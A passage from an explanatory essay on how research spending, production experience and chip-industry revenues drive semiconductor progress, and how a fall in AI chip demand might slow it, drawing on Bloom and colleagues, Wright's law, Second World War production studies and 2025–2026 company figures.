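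Between 1971 and 2014 this measure of research effort rose 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily at about 35% a year. (This rate is continuously compounded, as are the other growth rates below, and equals about 42% from one year to the next.) Research productivity, the percentage improvement per unit of research effort, therefore fell 18-fold. If it had stayed constant, 18 times as much research would have made chips improve 18 times as fast.

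Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in almost everything they studied, including crop yields, medicine and the sales growth of individual companies. Van Reenen (2017), a co-author of the paper, concluded in a research brief that growth in rich countries will slow unless research inputs keep rising.

### A model of research and progress

An equation from the economics of growth describes this pattern. Let A be the level of the technology, here the number of transistors on a chip, and let S be research effort. The growth rate of A, written g, is then

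g = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

This is the equation from Epoch AI's GATE model, with a and β in place of θ and φ, and research effort in place of money. Forecasters also apply it to AI algorithms. A higher λ means extra research brings more extra progress, and a higher β means improvements get harder more quickly. Doubling research effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 68% if λ is 0.75, perhaps because some teams repeat each other's work.

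If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep chips improving at 35% a year forever. If β is 0.2, research becomes about 13% less productive each time the number of transistors doubles.

For g to stay constant, the growth of S^λ must exactly offset the growth of A^β. If research effort grows at a rate n, S^λ grows at λn. Since A grows at g, A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

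λn = βg, and therefore g = (λ/β) × n

In the long run, which economists call the steady state, the pace of progress depends on how fast research effort grows. A single permanent increase in effort speeds up progress for a while, but progress gradually slows to its earlier pace as the problems get harder.

Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 and estimated β by dividing the fall in research productivity, about 7% a year, by the growth in transistors, 35% a year. The result, 0.2, is the lowest for any field they calculated, compared with a value above 3 for the American economy as a whole. Research productivity in chips has fallen quickly because the industry has expanded research so much, not because the field is unusually difficult. They suggest that research expanded because demand grew so fast that companies found it worth paying for ever more expensive improvements.

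### When research effort stops growing

To work out what happens if spending levels off, take a chip industry that is growing at g = 35% a year and call its current level of technology 1. If research effort stays flat, growth falls as A rises, and after t years

growth rate = g / (1 + βgt)

A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

The second formula holds because A^β increases by the same amount, βg, every year. With β at 0.2, this amount is 0.07. After ten years A^β is 1.7, so A is 1.7^5, or about 14. The growth rate has fallen from 35% to 35%/1.7, or about 21%.

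If research effort suddenly halves and stays at that level, growth immediately drops to 17.5% and A^β rises by only 0.035 a year. After ten years, A^β is 1.35, so A is about 4.5. The same method works for other changes in research effort.

| Research effort from now on | Growth rate after ten years | Increase in transistors per chip over ten years | Delay compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
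| Keeps growing 7% a year | 35% | 33-fold | None |
| Grows 3.5% a year | 27% | 21-fold | 1.3 years |
| Stays flat | 21% | 14-fold | 2.4 years |
| Halves at once | 13% | 4.5-fold | 5.7 years |
| Falls by 90% at once | 3% | 1.4-fold | 9 years |

In this model, a plateau in research slows progress gradually but doesn't stop it. Even after ten years with no growth in effort, the industry would be where the old trend would have put it after about seven and a half years. The shortfall keeps growing, and after twenty years A would have risen 80-fold, compared with about 1,100-fold on the old trend.

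Cutting research effort slows progress far more than holding it steady. If effort has been growing at 7% a year, halving it returns the industry to the level of ten years earlier. That many researchers improved chips by 35% a year then, but would now improve them by 17.5% a year because the easier improvements are no longer available. Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

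Because β is low for chips, research gets harder slowly enough for the industry to rely on constant effort for quite a long time. If β were 3.4, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the economy as a whole, growth would fall from 35% to 16% after one year of constant effort and to below 3% after ten.

These calculations describe the number of transistors on a chip and don't directly measure how much computation a dollar buys. They also cover only research budgets, and a company can finish its research on a new generation but be unable to afford the factory. The equation also leaves out whatever manufacturers learn by making chips. If that learning is important, a fall in sales would do more harm than the table suggests.

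### Duplicated work

The table assumes that λ is 1, meaning the second thousand researchers are as useful as the first thousand. This is doubtful because rival companies often work on the same problem in secret. Bloom and colleagues repeated their analysis with λ at 0.75 and found that research productivity in chips fell by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%. Economists disagree on the right value, and some think λ could exceed 1 because researchers help one another.

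With λ at 0.75, β has to be about 0.15 to match the same history. A ten-year plateau in effort then produces a 17-fold rise in transistors, and an immediate halving of effort produces a 6-fold rise. Both rises are larger than with λ at 1, because part of the lost work would have been duplicated anyway. This is only reassuring if the cuts fall on duplicated work. But investors who pull back may drop the one company with an unusual idea and keep funding five that are doing much the same thing.

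Research money that arrives in a sudden boom may buy less progress than the same amount spread over a decade. If an industry tries to double its research within a year, teams will get in each other's way and companies will have to hire less able people. Bloom and colleagues expect these problems to be smaller if the increase is gradual.

### Scarce researchers

New money can also raise salaries instead of adding researchers. Suppose a chip industry has a research budget of $10 billion and employs 50,000 researchers at $200,000 each. Demand surges and companies double the budget. Training a chip engineer takes years, so at first companies mostly compete for existing engineers. If they can find only 15,000 more, the $20 billion will pay 65,000 people about $308,000 each, and doubling the budget will have raised research effort by only 30%. In the model with λ at 1, the growth rate of chips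 would rise from 35% to about 46%, compared with 70% if the number of researchers had doubled.

The economist Austan Goolsbee made this argument about American government research in 1998. The number of scientists and engineers responds slowly to higher pay, so a significant part of any increase in public funding raises the pay of people who would have done research anyway. Private companies then have to match those salaries, and may do less research themselves.

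If a slump cut the industry's budget from $20 billion back to $10 billion and researchers accepted lower pay, the industry could keep most of them and lose much less than half of its research. But employers tend to dismiss people before they cut salaries, and a good engineer can move to another industry. If many leave and retrain, the industry can't get them back quickly when demand returns. So the scarcity of researchers, which makes progress less sensitive to money during a boom, may not protect it during a bust.

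High pay affects the historical measurements as well. Bloom and colleagues argue that their method allows for less talented recruits, because such recruits earn less and so add less to research spending. But they divided chip budgets by the income of graduates in general. If chip engineers' pay rose faster than other graduates' pay, some of the apparent 18-fold rise in research effort reflects higher pay. In that case, research productivity fell by less than they estimate, and β is lower.

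### Delays between research and products

In the equation, research improves chips immediately, but real chips take years to design. If the delay is four years and research effort stops growing today, chip progress will stay on trend for four years and then slow. With β at 0.2 and λ at 1, transistors per chip would rise 23-fold over ten years, compared with 14-fold without the delay. If effort halves, they would rise 10-fold instead of 4.5-fold.

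The delay only postpones the loss. It also means that an industry recovering from a slump will keep producing disappointing chips for several years after its research budgets return to normal.

### Disputes about the measurements

The factor of 18 depends on which research counts. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so much of its later research may have had little to do with Moore's law. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's research by the share of its patents in semiconductors, effort rose only 8-fold. A broader count that included all research at specialist chip companies gave a 26-fold rise. Intel's own research rose 347-fold, mainly because the company was tiny in 1971, when it accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research. An earlier draft of the paper put the main estimate at 75-fold.

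Although this range is wide, progress over a decade depends much more on what happens to spending than on which of these historical series is right. During ten years of flat effort, transistors per chip rise 17-fold with the 8-fold estimate and 14-fold with the 26-fold estimate. If effort halves, they rise 4.8-fold and 4.4-fold.

Other critics object to the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Measured by the number of transistors each researcher added to a chip per year, research was more than 100,000 times as productive in 2014 as in 1971. This is a fair objection to the paper's title, but it doesn't affect the calculations above, because an industry that adds a constant number of transistors each year grows more and more slowly in percentage terms. Percentage growth matters because users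 who want a model to train twice as fast need percentage improvements.

*Draft for comment*, a post for a forum on technological progress, argues that progress doesn't necessarily stagnate when ideas get harder to find. The equation supports this as long as research effort can keep growing, as it did in chips for more than forty years, but the forecast changes when the money for that growth runs out.

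### Whether the research caused the progress

A more serious problem for the model is that Bloom and colleagues had almost no variation in progress to explain, because they assumed that transistor counts grew at a steady 35% a year while research effort rose. Suppose transistor counts would have doubled every two years whatever anyone spent, and companies spent more on research only because they were earning more. The data would look the same, and the same calculation would give a β of 0.2, but halving research wouldn't slow progress at all. The estimate of β therefore assumes that research drives progress, which the historical trend alone can't establish.

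The strict version of the exogenous view is hard to believe. Chip companies had every reason to save money, so they are unlikely to have increased their research effort 18-fold if the same improvements would have arrived without it. The industry also treated a doubling of transistor density as a target and organised its research to meet it. On that account, companies spent more because the next doubling had become harder, and the extra spending kept progress steady.

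A weaker version is more plausible. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may have shifted towards "defensive" research, which protects their market position without advancing the technology much. A company might also duplicate a rival's work to avoid falling behind and losing customers, even though the industry as a whole gains nothing. If much of the increase in research was like this, a moderate cut could slow progress in chips less than the model implies. Discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, would also continue to reach chipmakers regardless of their own budgets.

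We can roughly estimate the effect of a smaller market by combining the two steps and assuming that chip companies adjust research to demand as drug companies adjust their output of new drugs. If the market for chips halved permanently and research responded in proportion, as Acemoglu and Linn's results imply for drugs, research would also halve and transistors per chip would rise 4.5-fold in ten years. If research responded as weakly as Dubois and colleagues estimate, it would fall by only 15% and transistors per chip would rise about 10-fold. Chip research could well be more sensitive to demand than either estimate implies, because each new generation needs such a large budget that a company may have to skip it when sales fall.

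## What more production buys

When sales fall, chipmakers also make fewer chips and get less practice at making them. Under Wright's law, costs fall as producers gain practice. Theodore Wright proposed the law in 1936, based on the cost of building a given aeroplane in a given plant, and economists have since applied it to whole industries. If this kind of learning drives progress in chips, a slump would slow that progress even if no research budget were cut.

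### Two laws that draw the same curve

Let Z be the number of units ever made, which economists call experience, and let Z0 and c0 be the experience and unit cost at the start. Wright's law is then

cost = c0 × (Z/Z0)^(−b)

A higher b means cost falls faster as experience grows. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.32 as a typical value. With this value, cost falls by 20% each time experience doubles, so the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th.

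Moore's law, in the loose sense of steady improvement with time, is

cost = c0 × e^(−mt)

where t is the time in years and m is the rate at which cost falls. Production does not appear in this formula.

McNerney and colleagues derive a curve like Wright's from a model of trial and error. Suppose a part costs somewhere between 0 and 1, and engineers try random new versions and keep any that are cheaper. When the part costs 0.5, half of the new versions are cheaper and save 0.25 on average, so the average trial saves 0.125, or a quarter of the cost. When the part costs 0.1, only a tenth of the new versions are cheaper, and the average trial saves 0.005, or a twentieth of the cost. Each halving of cost takes about twice as many trials as the one before, which gives a b of 1. In most products, changing one part also changes others, and engineers keep the change only if the whole group becomes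 cheaper. If each change affects three parts, b falls to a third, which is close to the typical value.

This model relates progress to the number of trials, so it produces Wright's law only if engineers run more trials when the factory makes more units. A research laboratory can also run trials without selling anything.

The two laws are hard to tell apart because most successful products sell in steadily growing numbers. If output grows exponentially at a rate g, experience also grows at g, so Z/Z0 equals e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

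cost = c0 × e^(−bgt)

Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. If production grows exponentially at rate g, cost also falls exponentially over time, at rate m = bg, where b is the learning exponent. For AI chips, with new capacity growing 2.7-fold a year, as it did in 2025, a b of 0.4 would account for the whole 49% annual rise in computation per dollar, but so would a time trend with no learning from production.

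In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, solar panels and beer. For each year, they fitted the laws only to data from earlier years and forecast the later ones. Wright's law forecast slightly better, mainly over long periods, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the two laws. Wright's law also had an advantage because its forecasts used each industry's actual later output, which a real forecaster would not know.

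The formulas imply this near-tie, since cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that combined time and experience. It fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. When two causes always rise together, a statistical method can attribute nearly all of the effect to either one. Annual output rarely fell much in their data, so few cases could show what happens when demand collapses.

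### When lower prices cause the sales

The economist William Nordhaus raised a more serious problem, similar to the one that weakens Schmookler's evidence on inventions and sales. Even if a company learns nothing from production, cost and experience will be correlated because falling prices attract buyers, which increases production.

Suppose a product gets 10% cheaper every year only because of outside science. Each 1% fall in price raises sales by 2%, and demand also grows by 10% a year for other reasons. Sales and experience then both grow by about 30% a year. An economist who compares cost with experience will find a b of about 0.33, or a 21% fall in cost per doubling, which is almost exactly the typical value. But the true b is zero, and the product would keep getting 10% cheaper every year even if sales collapsed.

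Chips are very exposed to this problem, since people find new uses for computation as it gets cheaper.

### Five years after a break

The two laws predict different costs once output stops growing at a steady rate. In an invented industry, output has grown at g = 0.5, or about 65% a year, and b is 0.4, so cost falls by about 24% with each doubling of experience. The matching time law has m = 0.2. After this growth, one year's output equals half of everything the industry has ever made. If output then stays flat for five years, experience rises to 3.5 times its starting level, and cost falls to 3.5^(−0.4), or 61%, of its starting level.

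The last column of the table assumes that half of the old trend came with time and half with production, so m is 0.1 and b is 0.2. All figures are costs after five years, as a percentage of the starting cost.

| Output over the five years | Progress comes only with time | Progress comes only with production | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at 0.5 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Grows at 0.25 | 37% | 49% | 42% |
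| Stays flat | 37% | 61% | 47% |
| Halves at once | 37% | 72% | 52% |
| Stops | 37% | 100% | 61% |

Even if all progress comes with production, halving output slows progress but doesn't stop it, because the industry keeps adding to its experience. After five years, cost has fallen as far as it would have in 1.6 years on the old trend, or 3.3 years in the half-and-half case. The last row assumes that nobody forgets how to make the product while the factories are closed.

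Cost falls further with flat spending than with flat output, because the same money buys more units as they get cheaper. If buyers spend the same amount every year and prices follow costs, cost falls to 54% in the production-only case, compared with 61% when output is flat.

A plateau in output sets an industry back more if it has been growing very fast. If all the recent improvement in AI chips came from experience, continuing the current trend would cut the cost of computation to 14% of its present level in five years. If output stayed flat, the cost would fall only to 49%.

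### American war production

Economists need a case in which buyers didn't respond to price and output didn't grow smoothly to measure how much progress comes from experience. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American military production during the Second World War. The US Army grew from about 190,000 men in September 1939 to more than 1.4 million by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942.

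The government paid less attention to price as the war went on. In 1940, price was one of 12 criteria officials used to place contracts. The March 1942 list had three: fast delivery, keeping the best factories free for the hardest products, and choosing companies that needed little new machinery. A review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

Output also rose, levelled off and fell within a few years, so experience was less closely tied to time than usual. Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work per car kept falling. This suggests experience mattered more than the current rate of output. Data on one product can't separate the effect of experience from that of time, so Lafond and colleagues needed many products with different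 histories.

Lafond and colleagues compiled three sets of data. The first contains 152 monthly series on the hours of work needed per unit, mostly for aircraft but also for ships and Ford's vehicles. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, taken from a formerly secret handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third contains monthly price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department. For each set, they estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with growing experience and how much with the passage of time.

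| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

These results come from the 2020 working paper, with the fall per doubling calculated from its estimates of b. The later article, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions". In the five-year example, halving output would leave cost at 58% of its starting level if time accounts for 33% of progress, and at 48% if time accounts for 60%.

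Hours of work fell fastest partly because aircraft improved unusually quickly, and perhaps because new machines replaced labour. The figures for unit costs and contract prices are closer to what chip buyers care about, because chip factories depend heavily on expensive machinery.

But the result for contract prices is the least reliable. In the *Online Appendix* (2021) to the article, Lafond and colleagues gave each branch of the War Department its own time trend, and the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared. The effect on hours of work remained in the same test. It halved, though, when they used the previous month's experience instead of the current month's, which would raise the share due to time to about 55%.

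Lafond and colleagues also had to guess how much experience companies had before the war. For aircraft, they assumed that earlier production equalled about a fifth of wartime production. They calculate that time's share could exceed about 70% only if these guesses were implausible. So the war data are good evidence that both causes mattered, but they don't establish the exact split.

Experience made some products much cheaper but had little effect on others, and the prices of clothing and other common goods rose during the war. Building more doesn't always lower costs in peacetime either. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) point out in *The structure of technological learning* that nuclear reactors became more expensive worldwide as countries built more of them, although South Korea cut its costs.

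### What the time trend contains

In the war data, "exogenous" progress means progress unrelated to how many units of a particular product had been made. It reduced hours of work by about 2.2% a month, or 23% a year, which is very fast for general scientific progress. New machinery and the spread of mass production probably account for some of the reduction, and companies might not have invested in either without the government's orders.

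If so, the estimates understate how much total demand mattered. Lafond and colleagues tested for such an effect by adding the whole country's war production to the analysis, but the results were inconsistent. They also had no monthly research figures for each product. Research grew very fast during the war and may have contributed to both the time trend and the apparent effect of experience.

Two other features of the war make the comparison with chips uncertain. The government usually renegotiated contracts to match a company's actual costs, so companies had less reason to save money than a chipmaker with rivals has. Chipmakers may therefore learn more from production than war factories did. But war factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, while chip companies replace their designs every few years and may lose some of what they learned.

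### Learning under pressure

Officials could give more orders to plants that were improving quickly, even though the war as a whole was not a response to cheap aircraft. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) found clear signs of this in 61 American aircraft plants, which made 83 models. Older studies of learning that ignored it would have credited higher production with some of the improvement that had led to the orders.

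Ilzetzki got around the problem by using changes in demand that came from military strategy. Commanders who wanted more bombers and fewer fighters weren't reacting to the productivity of one bomber plant. So he measured demand for each production line by the number of aircraft of the same broad type that all other plants were making. Each additional 1% of demand raised productivity in the average plant by about a third of a percent. He measured productivity as output per unit of labour and capital combined, allowing for machines running longer hours.

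Plants that were working close to capacity at the start of the war improved the most. In the year after an increase in demand, their productivity grew 60% to 100% more than that of plants with room to spare. Busy plants were more likely to replace custom work with production lines. They moved about 10% of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months, and they limited absences better than other plants. In 1940, President Roosevelt had asked for 50,000 planes. Two leading economists thought the country could not produce that many, but the industry built twice that number in 1944 alone.

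Managers have to find better ways of working to fill new orders when they have no idle machines to switch on. If this is true of chip factories, manufacturers may have learned more from the AI boom than the number of chips they made suggests. A slump that left factories half idle would then remove much of the pressure to improve, so progress could slow more than Wright's law implies.

Kazuhiro Mishina studied Boeing's Seattle plant, which made almost nothing but the B-17 bomber, partly because the programme was too short for general technological progress to matter much. According to Lafond and colleagues, he found that productivity stopped growing when the plant cut production, and he rejected cumulative output as the cause of the earlier gains. If the same were true of chips, even flat output might end most learning in the factory. But Lafond and colleagues did not find this pattern in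 their much larger collection of products, and Ford's armoured car is a counterexample.

### Machines, quality and research

The Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, was once a leading example of learning from production. Sixteen shipyards built 2,699 of them in four years, according to a draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999). Earlier economists had attributed the large fall in labor hours per ship to the growing experience of workers and managers.

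Thompson (2001) uses wartime records of investment and the ships' condition to show that estimates of learning change considerably once they account for new equipment. Part of the improvement also came from building lower-quality ships. In the original 1997 draft, Thompson measured quality at one of the largest yards by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew.

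The finding about quality is a strong objection, because a cheaper ship that is more likely to break isn't clear evidence of progress. The finding about machinery is a weaker argument against demand, because the shipyards bought the equipment to meet the government's demand for more ships. It does matter for what happens after orders stop, since a shipyard keeps its cranes but its workers may leave and take their skills with them.

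Sinclair, Steven Klepper and Wesley Cohen raised another objection, summarised by Lafond and colleagues, based on evidence from a chemical company. Costs followed experience most closely for products whose production the company had run research projects to improve. Much of the cost reduction seems to have come from that research, and the company had more reason to research products that it made in large quantities. A 10% saving is worth $100 million a year on a product that costs $1 billion a year to make, but only $1 million on one that costs $10 million.

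This progress still depends on demand, but a company that expects sales to recover from a slump can pay for the research while its factories are producing less. Funk and Magee, also cited by Lafond and colleagues, found substantial progress in technologies before anyone sold them, which cannot come from experience in commercial production.

The effects of research and experience also can't simply be added together, because an experience curve already includes some of the research in the research model. Subtracting the full loss from each would overstate the total loss.

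### Memory chips and the next design

Economists have studied how memory chip makers learn from production. A silicon wafer costs nearly the same to process whether or not the chips on it work, so a manufacturer can lower the cost of each working chip by finding and fixing the causes of defects. If a $10,000 wafer holds 100 chips, each working chip costs $200 when 50 work and $125 when 80 work.

In a 1994 study that Lafond and colleagues summarise, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow examined whether making one generation of DRAM, the main type of working memory in computers, helped companies make the next. They found evidence that it did for only two of the seven memory chips. This suggests that much of what manufacturers learned was specific to the chip they were making, though the study may have missed some effects.

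The initial cost of a new chip can depend heavily on how much experience carries over from the old one. Suppose b is 0.4 and a company has made 10 million chips of an old design before it starts on a new one. If all its experience carries over, the new chip would have been 32% more expensive at the start had the company made and sold only 5 million of the old one. If none carries over, weak sales of the old chip don't affect the new chip's cost through learning.

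If learning from production didn't carry over from one generation to the next, it would make each generation cheaper during its life but add little to progress over decades. Long-run improvement would come mainly from research and better equipment. A slump in sales could still slow that improvement by reducing the money for both, but the lost production experience would matter much less than in the production-only column of the five-year table.

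Irwin and Klenow also found strong learning between companies, including companies in different countries. If one manufacturer cut production, its rivals' output could still help it improve. Progress in memory chips therefore depends partly on worldwide production, so the effects of one company's bad year don't reliably show what a global slump would do.

AI chips share factories with other products, which raises the question of whether making those products also makes AI chips cheaper. Atouife and Jenkins examine a similar question for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main types need different materials and production methods. If forecasters assume that both types share one experience curve, sales of one will lower the forecast cost of the other, even if nobody is building it. Atouife and Jenkins think some knowledge probably passes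 between the types, but not all of it.

Different chips made with the same manufacturing process probably have more in common than the two electrolysers. If AI chips account for a third of the output of a process, and AI orders halve while other orders stay flat, total output falls by only a sixth. With the numbers from the five-year example, the cost of AI chips would then fall to 64% of its starting level if all chips on the process shared their learning, and to 72% if AI chips learned only from their own production. Learning about defects on a shared process is probably closer to the first case, and learning that depends on a particular AI design is probably closer to the second.

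## How chip sales pay for better chips

Sales of different chips made with the same manufacturing process fund the same research and add to the same production experience. When a phone maker and an AI company both buy from TSMC, each pays part of the cost of developing the next process. If demand for AI slumped, the effect on chip research would therefore depend on how much of each supplier's income comes from AI and how soon its managers cut research when sales fall.

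### From a data centre to a research laboratory

Nvidia's sales doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026. NVIDIA reported that data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of this. Its products cost about a quarter of total sales to make. Another $9.2 billion went on operating expenses, which cover research, sales staff and administration. In Nvidia's financial year to January 2025, research made up 79% of these expenses. If that share hasn't changed, Nvidia spent about $7.3 billion on research in the latest quarter, or 6% of its sales. It returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the same three months.

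TSMC spent NT$246.4 billion (about $8 billion) on research in 2025, or 6.5% of its revenue. The share fell from 7.1% the year before because revenue grew faster than research spending. TSMC's capital expenditure, which pays for factories and machines, was much larger at $40.9 billion in 2025, according to AllMind AI's *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. The company plans to raise that to between $60 billion and $64 billion in 2026, as 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会* from its October call with investors.

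Part of that money goes to ASML for lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. ASML (2026) reported third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion and expects €44 billion to €45 billion for the year. Its research spending has barely changed during the boom. In the second quarter it spent €1.3 billion on research on sales of €9.3 billion, according to ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026). For the fourth quarter it expects to spend about €1.2 billion on sales of €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion. Research would then fall from 14% of sales to about 8% in six months.

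The three large makers of memory chips are Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. In October 2026, Samsung forecast that its quarterly operating profit would rise more than 780% from a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Micron spent $3.8 billion on research in its financial year to August 2025, about 10% of its sales.

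Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. If AI companies bought fewer chips next year, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers for much of what it had ordered, which would give the suppliers' research budgets some protection.

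These figures make it possible to trace a single order through the supply chain. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre, half of that goes to Nvidia, and Nvidia pays $500 million to memory makers and $500 million to TSMC. TSMC puts 35% of its revenue into capital expenditure, roughly its rate for 2026, and a quarter of that goes to ASML. If every company spends its average share of sales on research, the order pays for the following.

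| Company | Money received | Share spent on research | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $5 billion | 6.3% | $315 million |
| Memory makers | $500 million | 10% | $50 million |
| TSMC | $500 million | 6.5% | $33 million |
| ASML | $44 million | 11% | $5 million |

About 4% of the price of the data centre pays for research, and Nvidia does nearly four-fifths of it. An AI order therefore contributes much more to designing chips than to making transistors smaller. The table leaves out other equipment makers and uses averages, but an extra dollar of sales may add nothing to research in the short run, as with ASML's steady budget.

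### How much of the demand comes from AI

TSMC made 68% of its revenue from high-performance computing in the third quarter of 2026 and 21% from smartphones, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. High-performance computing includes processors for personal computers and ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

A narrower measure counts only AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic for AI in data centres. They brought in about 15% of TSMC's revenue in 2024. In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its accelerator revenue would grow 55% to 60% a year from 2024 to 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At that rate, accelerators would bring in about $33 billion in 2026, or a fifth of TSMC's revenue.

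Demand for AI accelerators also increases sales of the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI data centres need. AI's share of TSMC's revenue must therefore lie between a fifth and two-thirds, and 40% is a reasonable middle figure. TSMC earns 79% of its wafer revenue from its leading-edge processes, those labelled 7 nanometres and below. If nearly all AI chips use these processes and AI makes up 40% of revenue, AI accounts for about half of leading-edge sales.

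AI's share of orders for new equipment is probably higher, because chipmakers buy machines mainly to expand. ASML says its customers keep raising their forecasts, mainly because of how large and long-lasting they expect AI investment to be. Some want to place orders for 2029 and 2030. Most of the AI chips those machines would make have no buyer yet, so much of this demand is based on expectations.

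### What managers can cut, and how soon

A chipmaker that loses sales can save money fastest by stopping construction. Intel began building Fab 42, a large factory in Arizona, in 2011. Sales of personal computers fell by about 10% in 2013, and Intel halted the project in January 2014. By then it had completed about $1 billion of construction, according to *Slowing Moore’s Law*. Intel announced in 2017 that it would finish the factory, and production started in 2020.

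Weak demand delayed Fab 42 by years, but it did not delay Intel's next generation of chips nearly as much. Intel had planned to make its 14-nanometre chips at Fab 42 and made them in its existing factories instead. Its following process, labelled 10 nanometres, arrived years late, but mainly because Intel had trouble getting it to work.

Chipmakers cut research more slowly than construction when sales fall. The price of memory collapsed in 2022 and 2023, and Micron's annual sales fell from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion. It cut capital expenditure from about $12 billion to less than $8 billion, but spent $3.1 billion on research in both years. Managers have good reason to protect research, because a new process takes years to develop and a company that stops halfway will have nothing competitive to sell when demand recovers. Micron's slump was short, though, and managers who expected low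 sales to last would probably have cut research too.

How soon a cut affects products depends on the kind of research:

| Spending | Example | When a cut made in 2027 would show |
|---|---|---|
| Factories and machines | New TSMC plants | Within one to three years, as fewer chips |
| Chip design | A new AI processor | After about two to four years |
| Manufacturing process | The successor to TSMC's A14 | In the early 2030s |
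| New kinds of machine | The successor to today's newest lithography | In the late 2030s or later |

TSMC is developing A14, a process to follow its 2-nanometre generation. TSMC says the work is going smoothly, and 张 reports that trial production should begin in 2027 and volume production in 2028. TSMC has already paid for most of the research, so a slump in 2027 would mainly affect how much A14 capacity it builds.

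Lithography takes even longer. ASML's newest machines, known as High-NA, use larger optics to draw finer patterns. In 2016, ASML bought a stake in part of the German optics company Zeiss to help develop these machines. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung and TSMC committed to using them, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). TSMC plans to start in 2030, 14 years after the investment in Zeiss. A programme that long has to continue through several rises and falls in the chip market.

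ASML has income that should hold up when orders for new machines fall. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in €3.3 billion from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already own. That figure is revenue, not profit, but it is nearly three times the company's quarterly research budget.

### Two programmes that shared one deal

High-NA is a version of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light. In 2012, EUV was late and expensive, and ASML asked its largest customers to help pay for it. Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to ASML's research over five years. They also bought 23% of its shares for about €3.9 billion, but ASML passed that money on to its other shareholders.

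The research money came to €276 million a year, at a time when ASML was spending about €590 million a year on research. Intel said the aim was to bring the new equipment into use up to two years sooner. But chipmakers began volume production with EUV only in 2018 and 2019. ASML and its suppliers struggled for years to make the light source bright enough, and extra money could not solve that problem quickly. The time the deal saved is hard to estimate, because nobody knows when EUV would have arrived without it. But three competitors would hardly have paid for the same supplier's research if they had expected the machines to arrive on time anyway.

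Intel intended two-thirds of its own contribution for a different project, the move to larger silicon wafers. Chipmakers were using wafers 300 mm across and hoped to switch to 450 mm. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so it yields more than twice as many chips. If it costs less than 2.25 times as much to process, each chip becomes cheaper.

Equipment makers had much less to gain. If a machine processes the same number of wafers an hour whatever their size, a factory that needs nine machines for 300 mm wafers needs only four for 450 mm wafers to make the same number of chips. The equipment maker would have to redesign the machine and then sell fewer than half as many, which would reduce its revenue unless chip demand grew a great deal or customers accepted a much higher price. The drop in sales would be smaller for lithography machines, because they expose a wafer one patch at a time.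 Only a handful of chipmakers were large enough to want the new size.

ASML paused its work on 450 mm wafers in November 2013, after its customers had decided to wait, and the industry later gave up the plan. Three chipmakers had backed both this programme and EUV at ASML in the same year. They kept paying for EUV, which they needed to make smaller transistors, and dropped the larger wafers. The abandoned project could probably have worked technically, but too few buyers were willing to pay for it.

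### Rock's law and the smallest market worth serving

Rock's law holds that the cost of chipmaking equipment doubles about every four years. Factory costs have risen more slowly. Gwern's figures run from $1.5 billion for a factory in 1998 to more than $32 billion for one TSMC has planned for 2028, which is a doubling about every seven years. If costs had doubled every four years, the 2028 factory would cost more than $270 billion.

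Part of the increase reflects larger plants, but the same capacity also costs more with newer processes. According to DIGITIMES, for each 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, TSMC has to invest significantly more for its 2-nanometre process than for its 3-nanometre one, and more again for A14.

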